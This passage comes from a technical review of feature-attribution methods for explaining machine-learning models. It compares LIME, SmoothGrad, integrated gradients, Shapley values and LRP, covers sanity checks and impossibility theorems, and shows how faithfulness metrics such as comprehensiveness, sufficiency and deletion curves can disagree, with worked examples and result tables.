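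Access to gradients therefore doesn't change what these two methods measure, but it can affect how many samples they need. The number of samples proven to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features for C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of that number for SmoothGrad. In experiments on three datasets with 2 to 15 features, the two explanations were close after only about 100 noisy copies. An image with 150,000 pixel values would be a much harder test for C-LIME.

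The equivalence depends on Gaussian noise. If the samples for the cubic come from a uniform distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gradient is still 0, but the slope of the best line is −1.2. The equivalence also does not apply to ordinary LIME, which removes whole patches or words.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the comparison to eight methods. They show that each one fits a linear function to the model, and that the methods differ in which inputs they sample and whether the function must match the model's scores or its gradients.

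| Method | Inputs sampled | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Original plus Gaussian noise | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Original plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Original plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Original multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Original multiplied by a number close to 1 | Gradients |
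| LIME | Random subsets of features, with LIME's weights | Scores |
| Shapley values by regression | Random subsets of features, with Shapley weights | Scores |
| Leave-one-out | One feature at a time | Scores |

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error any linear function could achieve over all inputs. The proof finds an input where the explanation does badly and builds a neighbourhood around it. That input may be unrealistic, so the theorem doesn't show that every explanation fails on inputs people care about. It does show that no method is best for all neighbourhoods unless the model is linear.

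Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Shapley values, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. In each test, the methods that did best were those that sample changes similar to the ones used in the test, and they included gradient methods both times.

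Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that would recover the model exactly if it were linear. For continuous features, they recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return a linear model's weights. Integrated gradients and gradient times input return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so they suggest leaving out the multiplication. For features that are only present or absent, they recommend LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values.

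One reason to distrust removal for continuous features is that it tests only two values of each feature. If f(x) = sin(x) and the input is x = π, the score is 0 both at the input and when x is replaced by 0. Removal methods therefore give x no importance, even though the score changes as x moves between 0 and π.

This advice favours local sensitivity. In the two-investment example, a method that returns each investment's contribution to the prediction fails the recovery test, but its output is correct for someone who wants to know where the predicted money comes from. The choice of neighbourhood should therefore depend on the question. Sarpong and Commey include it among five choices that they think every study using such explanations should report.

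### Testing the surrogate against the model

One can check a surrogate's predictions against the model's scores on new inputs. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) did this with a small neural network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. He chose 50 points where the network was undecided between the two classes, fitted a logistic surrogate around each using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and measured the squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities on fresh samples.

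| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 |

The surrogates were least accurate close to the point they were supposed to explain. The average error over the whole neighbourhood doesn't reflect this because few samples fall near the point. At the explained points, the surrogates' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average.

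These conditions were hard for a surrogate because the network's output changes quickly at points where it is undecided, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 reaches across much of the dataset. The size of the error may therefore differ for other models, but the test is easy to repeat because it requires only the model's outputs.

Burger also checked whether altered inputs were physically possible. He added Gaussian noise to five columns of US census data: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. About 73 percent of the resulting records violated a physical constraint, mostly because they had negative gains or losses. Most people in the data have zero for both, and the noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of the samples. Preserving the correlations between columns didn't help.

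The 73 percent figure applies to Gaussian noise on these columns and is not a general error rate for LIME. On a different set of six columns, without capital gains or losses, LIME's own sampler violated the constraints in only 0.2 percent of cases. However, a detector of unusual records still flagged 36 percent of the sampler's records, compared with 10 percent of real records it had not seen.

Surrogates that are about equally accurate can still rank different features first. For 250 people in the census data, Burger kept LIME's fitting procedure but drew the samples from similar real records. Shuffling the columns of those samples, which breaks the links between features, changed the top-ranked feature in 20 percent of cases, but the surrogates' average squared error on real people rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

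### How many samples does a ranking need?

LIME and most estimates of Shapley values use random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different rankings. Random model output, such as sampled text, adds further noise.

Reported stability varies widely. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with fixed superpixels, and agreement between the rankings of the ten most important superpixels averaged 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues, using the narrow default width, found that two runs shared only about 11 of their top 20 patches (an overlap score of about 0.4), even with more than 2,000 samples. For Shapley values of words, *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) reports a rank correlation between runs of only 0.16 with 25 to 200 samples. The paper also warns that small errors in the values don't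 guarantee a stable ranking. Many words in a long text have nearly equal values, so a tiny error can reorder them.

The number of features explains part of the variation. In the document study, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with superpixels from one standard algorithm and 0.79 with those from another. It was 0.93 with text boxes and 0.98 with a four-by-four grid. As Telnoff and colleagues divided the page into more regions, LIME needed more samples to reach the same stability.

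Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of samples that should separate two features. It applies to methods that estimate each feature's importance as an average of independent samples, such as the simplest estimate of Shapley values. At 95 percent confidence, each feature needs about

n = (1.96 / gap)² × (variance of i + variance of j)

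samples, where the gap is the difference between the two importance values and each variance describes how much a feature's effect differs from sample to sample. If the gap is 0.02 and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.2, n is about 770. If the gap is only 0.01, n is about 3,070. Halving the gap quadruples the cost, so exact ties can never be resolved.

Goldwasser and Hooker propose an algorithm that starts with a small number of samples for every feature and adds more only for pairs whose order is still uncertain. For one person in the census data, the first 100 samples were enough for marital status, which led by a wide margin, and the algorithm used most of its additional samples on features that were closer in importance. Without such a procedure, rankings can be unstable. In a dataset of loan applicants, the researchers could not confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than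 a quarter of the people at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

More samples bring LIME's weights closer to a limit, but the limit itself can misrank the features. Garreau and von Luxburg derive it for tables. With four bins per column and a very wide neighbourhood, it is

weight of feature j = 4/3 × (average score with j in its original bin − overall average score)

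Both averages are taken over random values of all the other features. Suppose the model is f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the features are independent and standard normal, and the input is x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 2. The score is 4.2, and the product contributes 4 of it. Replacing x₁ or x₂ with zero lowers the score by 4, while replacing x₃ lowers it by only 0.2. But when x₁ stays in its top bin and x₂ varies, x₂ is negative as often as it is positive, so the product still averages zero. The limiting weights are 0 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.17 for x₃.

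For a table with 20 columns, the software's default neighbourhood is so wide that x₁ and x₂ get coefficients of only about 0.02 each. LIME therefore ranks x₃ first, and drawing more samples makes this ranking more repeatable but does not correct it. A user could detect the problem from the R², because the surrogate reproduces less than 1 percent of the variation in the scores.

An explanation can also be stable because its samples contain no information. Tan and colleagues propose a version of LIME that builds the distance weights into the sampling, so it draws nearby inputs more often and weights all samples equally. It converges to the same answer as LIME, and they report stable rankings after 200 to 400 samples. But by their formula, the chance of removing any given patch at a width of 0.25 is about one in nine million. For an image with 50 patches, all 400 samples would almost certainly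 be copies of the original. A fit to identical images gives the same result every time, but it can't show which patches matter. A wider neighbourhood avoids this problem. For a neighbourhood this narrow, leave-one-out is better because it needs only 51 queries and has no sampling noise.

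## Are gradient explanations more faithful?

Many errors in perturbation explanations arise because the methods run the model on inputs other than the one being explained. The plain gradient is computed at the original input, so it needs no black squares, mask tokens or other replacement values. One backward pass also gives the derivatives for all features, whereas leave-one-out has to run the model again for each feature.

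The gradient predicts the effect of very small changes almost exactly. For f = a² + 3b at a = 2 and b = 1, the derivatives are 4 and 3. Raising a by 0.01 should therefore raise the score by about 0.04, and the true increase is 0.0401. But raising a by 1 increases the score by 5 rather than 4, and setting a to zero lowers it by 4, half of what gradient times input predicts. The gradient's accuracy for larger changes depends on how sharply the model curves. Saturation is an extreme case, where the gradient is zero.

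### Noise, and inputs that can't change slightly

The gradient of a deep network can vary wildly where the output barely does. The function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

never differs from x by more than 0.01, so for most purposes the score simply rises with x. Its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 and changes sign about 300 times between x = 0 and x = 1. Each of these values is correct, but none of them helps someone who wants to know what happens if x rises by 0.1.

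SmoothGrad averages out such swings. If the noise it adds to x has a standard deviation of 0.005, the average here is within 0.0001 of 1 everywhere. At 0.0005, almost 90 percent of the swing remains. The user has to choose the standard deviation, and Arras, Puri and colleagues point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that there is no criterion for choosing it when nobody knows the right explanation. They also found that the usefulness of plain gradients varies greatly between models. On a grammar task, gradients located the subject of a verb well in BERT but hardly better than chance in Llama 3.2, a more recent language model.

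Text poses another difficulty, because a word can't change by a small amount. A point slightly away from the embedding of "good" usually doesn't represent any word. The derivative with respect to an embedding is also a vector of hundreds of numbers, which the user has to condense into one. Taking the vector's length discards the signs, so the result can't show whether the word counted for or against the prediction. Multiplying each number by the matching number in the embedding and adding the products gives a signed score, but this method, gradient times input, extrapolates to an embedding of zeros.

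The same difficulty affects yes/no columns in a table. Suppose z can only be 0 or 1, and consider three models: z, z² and 2z − z². All three output 0 when z = 0 and 1 when z = 1, so they agree on every possible input. But at z = 1 their gradients are 1, 2 and 0, while leave-one-out gives z an importance of 1 in all three. The gradient depends on the model's outputs between 0 and 1, and a network trained only on zeros and ones has no data there. Gradient explanations therefore also have the off-distribution problem, even though they never run the model on an altered input.

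### The path of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation, but they still require choosing a replacement value, the baseline, and they assign zero importance to any feature that already equals it. They also rely on gradients at artificial inputs along the line from the baseline to the input. For a photo with a black baseline, these are dimmed copies of the photo. For text, they are mixtures of embeddings that correspond to no sentence.

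The model's behaviour at these intermediate points can change the ranking. Let a and b be features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and let

f = a + b + 6(a − b) × a(1 − a)

The last term is zero whenever a is 0 or 1, so on all four possible inputs the model simply adds a and b. At a = b = 1, leave-one-out, Shapley values and the plain gradient all give 1 to each feature. Along the line where both features rise together from 0 to 1, the derivative with respect to a is 1 + 6a(1 − a), which averages 2, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − 6a(1 − a), which averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore give 2 to a and 0 to b. These attributions still add up to the score of 2, so a completeness check doesn't reveal the problem.

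*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a test for unwanted dependence on a baseline. The test shifts all the inputs and adjusts the network's biases so that the outputs stay the same. The explanations should stay the same too. For example, adding 10 to every input turns 2x at x = 3 into 2x − 20 at x = 13. The plain gradient is 2 in both cases. Gradient times input goes from 6 to 26, and so do integrated gradients and leave-one-out if their baseline stays at zero. Moving the baseline to 10 brings those two methods back to 6. A failure may therefore reflect a badly chosen baseline rather than a flaw in the method, but gradient times input has no baseline to adjust.

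### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the trained weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. The other compares the trained network's explanations with those of a copy that has memorised randomly shuffled labels.

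The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which produces crisp pictures of the object. These pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier. The pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

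In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, which explains both observations. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two unrelated networks have gradients of (0.3, −0.5, 0.8, −0.4) and (−0.7, 0.2, −0.6, 0.9). Multiplied by the picture, these become (0, 0, 0.8, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.9). Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, but with opposite signs. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, maps from integrated gradients did change when the weights were randomised.

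Maps from perturbation methods can also retain the look of the image. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on 565 images and compared the maps by pixel ranking (ignoring signs) and by edge pattern. A value near 0 means that the map changed completely, and a value of 1 means that it stayed the same. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

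| Method | VGG-16, ranking | VGG-16, edges | ViT-B/16, ranking | ViT-B/16, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| ε-LRP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Shapley values by regression | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

LIME and the Shapley method keep the edges because they score superpixels, whose borders come from the image rather than the network. How neatly such a map follows the object therefore reflects the quality of the segmentation. Some parts of the networks, such as the normalisation layers, kept their trained weights, which may explain part of the remaining similarity.

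Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. On 28 images, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.999 between RISE maps before and after randomisation, which by itself would suggest a clear failure. The rank correlation was −0.08, however, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. RISE gives every pixel a positive value, and when the values are close together, their order has little effect on cosine similarity. For example, the lists (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their rankings are reversed. Rank correlation is the relevant measure for someone who reads the ranking.

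Even guided backpropagation can pass the test in a different setting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps for a random network looked clearly different. The test is harder to interpret on photos with a single main object, because a map of that object may be right for the trained network and also resemble the edges an untrained network picks up.

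Passing the randomisation checks is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its maps would change completely with every new set of weights. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Randomisation may also make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a gradient map can change for reasons that have little to do with how well it described the trained network.

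Gradient methods can also pass the same perturbation test and still disagree with each other. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied the plain gradient, integrated gradients and the related method DeepLIFT to networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the location each method ranked highest changed the network's next decision about equally often, with average rates within 0.02 of each other. Yet for one type of network, the plain gradient assigned about 60 percent of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share to delivery time windows.

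Afifi also compared trained networks with randomised copies. For the network without a graph structure, disturbing the top-ranked location changed 47 percent of decisions before randomisation and 27 percent after. For a graph-based network, the figures were 49 and 12 percent. Afifi concludes that part of the first network's explanation comes from its architecture. Alternatively, the random network may have had almost no preference between actions, so that any disturbance could change its decision. The chosen action's log-probability fell by 6.18 in the trained network but only 0.01 in the random one.

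### A theorem that covers both families

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether one can use an attribution to predict how a model's score responds when one feature moves slightly from its current value. Their main theorem shows that for many popular methods, no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better answer than guessing.

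The theorem applies to methods that satisfy both completeness and **linearity**. If the baseline is a whole dataset, completeness uses an average as the baseline score. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution must equal what the method would give for that feature's function alone. SHAP with marginal draws has both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

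Suppose a user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours, g₀ and g₁, of the score when feature j moves by at most δ. For example, the score might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁. The user sees only the attributions and then decides, possibly with the help of a coin flip. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that behave like g₀, that the user correctly chooses g₀. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that behave like g₁, that the user correctly chooses g₁. The theorem states that

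specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and chooses g₁ at random with probability 0.3 reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

Two assumptions are necessary:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some chance of lying outside the δ-neighbourhood (but within the feature's range). A black image or a typical training set meets the condition on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values.
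- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the neighbourhood and straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this if g₀ and g₁ are themselves made of straight pieces.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution. Here is a small version. An applicant has savings of 5 (in thousands of dollars), the baseline is 0, and no other feature affects the score. Each model connects the following points with straight lines:

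| Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 (the applicant) | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |

Completeness and linearity require the explanation to attribute to savings the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, which is 3 in both models. But saving another thousand would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. An applicant who learns only that savings contributed +3 can't tell whether to save more or less.

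The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood and any target attribution, we can tilt the line outside the neighbourhood until the average over the baseline gives that target. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help, since the attribution still depends on the distant baseline. Leave-one-out isn't complete in general, but it also gives 3 for both models, so it fails on the same construction. The proof doesn't cover SHAP with conditional draws, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.

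The plain gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it answers the applicant's question correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a gradient-based test can separate models that are nearly flat in a feature from models that are not, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1. Their statement uses one step size for a whole class of models, which requires an extra assumption about how sharply the models curve. For example, the functions 0 and 1000x² both have a gradient of zero at x = 0, but a step of 0.01 raises the second by 0.1. For any smaller step, replacing 1000 with a large enough constant causes the same problem. If the curvature has a known upper bound, a small enough step exists.

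The theorem covers both marginal SHAP, which uses only outputs, and integrated gradients, which use derivatives, because both compare the input with a distant baseline. Whether a method uses perturbations or gradients therefore doesn't determine whether the theorem applies. The theorem also concerns only one kind of question. An attribution of +3 correctly answers "how much higher is the score than it would be with no savings?"

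The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a small family of models, such as ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1, while the derivative is 2a − 1. The two have opposite signs whenever a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time. Even for such simple models, using the attribution's sign to decide which way to change x would often give the wrong answer.

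### Ten networks for each dataset

To see whether ordinary training avoids the constructed cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They computed attributions for 20 test examples per network and used them for two tasks. The **recourse** task is to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score. The **spurious feature** task is to determine whether the score is unusually sensitive to a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

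The researchers found the right answers by querying the networks directly. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example in which only that feature varied, by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They then checked how well the attributions predicted these answers at 40 decision thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but both versions were often near chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for local slopes to remain informative over a wider range. The results were similar when they varied the features by as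 little as 1 percent or as much as 50 percent.

Bilodeau and colleagues got good results on tabular data with a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear function to the scores, with a penalty on large weights and no constant term. With a constant term and no penalty, this would be C-LIME, which converges to the same answer as SmoothGrad. These results support looking near the input, whether with derivatives or with outputs alone, but they are not evidence for the version of LIME that removes words or patches.

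The image results are limited evidence about everyday use, because each feature was a single pixel and people rarely ask which way to change one pixel. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations of whole regions would have done better or worse.

For a question as specific as the applicant's, it is simpler to query the model with savings of 4 and 6 and compare the scores than to compute any attribution.

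### Relevance propagation in transformers

LRP propagates the score backward through the model, layer by layer. Its original rule divides this relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, but transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. An attention layer, for example, multiplies value vectors, which carry information from each token, by attention weights computed from the same tokens. Anyone applying LRP to a transformer therefore has to choose how to split the relevance between the weights and the values.

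The CP-LRP variant of LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. Another variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights. Arras and colleagues show that both variants equal gradient times input with a modified backward pass. For instance, CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed when it computes the gradient, while AttnLRP halves the gradient at each product. Both methods therefore explain a partly simplified version of the network.

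Under the half-and-half rule, the share each input receives depends on the order in which a network multiplies them, even though the product is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at 2, 3 and 4, where the score is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ receives half of the 24, and x₁ and x₂ split the other half, receiving 6 each. Multiplying x₂ and x₃ first swaps the results for x₁ and x₃.

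| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient × input, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients, either grouping | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half-and-half rule, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half-and-half rule, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Each propagated score is the gradient-times-input value, halved once for every multiplication on the way back to the feature. A feature that enters the calculation later therefore ranks higher, even though setting any of the three to zero would reduce the model's output to zero. One can defend LRP as describing the computation rather than the function, so its scores should depend somewhat on how the multiplications are arranged. But the number of multiplications a feature passes through is a poor measure of its importance.

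The effect also occurs with trained weights. You and colleagues built two small attention networks for handwritten digits with the same weights, differing only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks correlated at 0.79 instead of 1, and had almost no correlation with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients were identical for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. These networks had no softmax. A standard transformer has one between the two multiplications, so their order can't simply be switched, and You and colleagues only suggest that the problem may carry over.

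They identify the softmax as another source of error. If all the raw attention scores are zero, the softmax still produces equal positive weights, so LRP can pass relevance back to tokens that provided no evidence. LRP's rule for the softmax also relies on a linear approximation, which may miss the large effect of removing a whole token.

You and colleagues then compared the methods on BERT models that classify short and long film reviews, from the SST and IMDB datasets. They measured each method's correlation with leave-one-out. They also deleted tokens from most to least important and in the reverse order, and recorded how much better the score held up in the reverse order, where a larger gap is better.

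| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On short reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much more than AttnLRP did. Most of this improvement came from the middle and later layers. Skipping the softmax in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher than skipping it in all twelve.

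The results in You et al. give reason to doubt their use of agreement with leave-one-out as a sign of faithfulness. Both LRP variants have larger gaps than leave-one-out on both datasets, and on IMDB the gaps are more than twice as large. Leave-one-out was at some disadvantage on IMDB because it had scored single tokens, while the test deleted blocks of 16. Redundancy could also explain the difference, since long reviews repeat their opinions and leave-one-out gives low scores to repeated evidence. You et al. acknowledge that masking tokens may produce off-distribution inputs.

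The correlation of 0.52 therefore shows that CP-LRP is the better of the two as a low-compute substitute for leave-one-out on short texts, but not that it better describes what BERT used. Likewise, the near-zero correlations for integrated gradients wouldn't on their own count against the method. The deletion results do count against it, at least in this study's settings, because on IMDB the score fell less when its top-ranked tokens were deleted first.

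## Can tests of faithfulness be trusted?

Many of the comparisons so far used the same kind of test, which removes the features that a method ranked highest and measures how far the score falls. Researchers use such indirect tests because nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary trained network, although some researchers have hand-built networks whose workings they do know. *Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for evaluating explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and reported that the field has no agreed standard.

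### What the common tests measure

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from a 2020 benchmark for text models by Jay DeYoung and colleagues. Let R be the set of features that an explanation picks out, usually the k highest-ranked ones. With v(S) as before,

comprehensiveness = v(all) − v(all except R)

sufficiency = v(all) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness is the loss from removing R, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the loss from keeping only R, so lower is better, despite the name.

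Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with RISE, cover every value of k:

deletion area = average over k from 0 to d of v(all except the top k)

insertion area = average over k from 0 to d of v(the top k)

If a ranking puts the features the model needs at the top, the score falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion. A small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve are therefore good.

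Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the attribution values and not just their order. It changes the input by a random amount I and compares the predicted change in the score with the actual one:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )²

These tests can disagree about a simple model. Take f = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c at a = b = c = 1 again, with zeros as replacement values. Leave-one-out gives a, b and c scores of 0, 0 and 0.3, while their Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If we break ties alphabetically, the leave-one-out ranking is c, a, b and the Shapley ranking is a, b, c.

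| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0.3 | 0 | Leave-one-out |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 1.0 | 0.3 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 0.3 | 1.0 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top two | 0 | 0.3 | Leave-one-out |
| Deletion area | 0.825 | 0.725 | Shapley |
| Insertion area | 0.725 | 0.825 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.17 | Leave-one-out |
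| Infidelity, removing all three at once | 1 | 0 | Shapley |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency support opposite explanations, and the two results reverse when k, the number of top-ranked features removed or kept, goes from one to two. The result for infidelity depends entirely on the choice of I, the perturbation applied to the input. If I removes one feature at a time, leave-one-out is guaranteed to score best.

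Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four features in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of three explanations best. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the tests can disagree even when the model isn't strange.

The insertion and deletion areas can also conflict. In the example above, the order a, c, b has the best possible insertion area and the worst possible deletion area, both 0.9. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the two areas are equivalent if both use the same replacement value, but its formula for deletion removes the least important features first. Deletion usually removes the most important features first, and the two curves then pass through different inputs.

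### Tests that share the methods' assumptions

Some tests are circular. Sarpong and Commey point out, for example, that any method with the completeness property trivially passes a test for completeness.

Removal tests are circular in a less obvious way. They rely on v(S), just as perturbation methods do, so unfamiliar inputs can distort the test as easily as the explanation. They also need a replacement value for removed features, and they favor explanations computed with the same value. In Covert and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, each ranking scored best when the test removed pixels the same way the explanation had.

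Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that even for linear models, which explanation methods score best depends on how the test changes the features. If the test sets features to zero, leave-one-out, RISE, gradient times input and integrated gradients all achieve the best possible deletion score. If it adds uniform random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. In the two-investment example, setting the first investment to zero changes the prediction more than setting the second to zero, but adding a random amount of up to a dollar changes it more when added to the second.

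Picard and colleagues then applied more than 15 methods to a ResNet-50. In the deletion test, the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement. The ranking was much steadier in the insertion test, but this isn't reassuring, because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Insertion starts with an image made up entirely of replacement values, so a method does well if it gets the network back to familiar inputs in a few steps. With most replacements, the network confidently predicted some class even when none of the original image was left. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data.

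Removal tests can also give a low score to an explanation that correctly answers a different question. The gradient of a linear model describes local sensitivity perfectly. Yet Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *The Directed Prediction Change* that it scored only marginally better than random numbers in a removal test on linear models of credit records and skin photos. This is partly because replacing a feature's value can raise or lower it. Suppose f = 2x, x = 3, and the replacement value is 5. "Removing" x raises the output from 6 to 10, so the test counts the positive gradient as a mistake, even though the output does rise with x. Iselborn and colleagues correct for the direction of each change so that the test measures local sensitivity, and they recommend using the corrected test alongside the original.

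A simple precaution is to avoid an exact match between test and method. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour in its tests, so that the tests don't share the black baseline of integrated gradients. But explanation methods often use average values too, so this shifts the advantage to those methods without removing it.

### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

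If a metric measures how good an explanation is, one could skip the theory of attribution and search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers don't do this. For two metrics, leave-one-out is already known to give the best-scoring explanation. The first metric is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The second is how well the order of the attributions matches the order of the drops in the model's output when each word is removed alone.

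As a harder target, Zhou and Shah chose comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with each averaged over all values of k. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to check. They used beam search, which tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising beginnings, extends each with every remaining word, and again keeps the best 100. These are the results for a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews:

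| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

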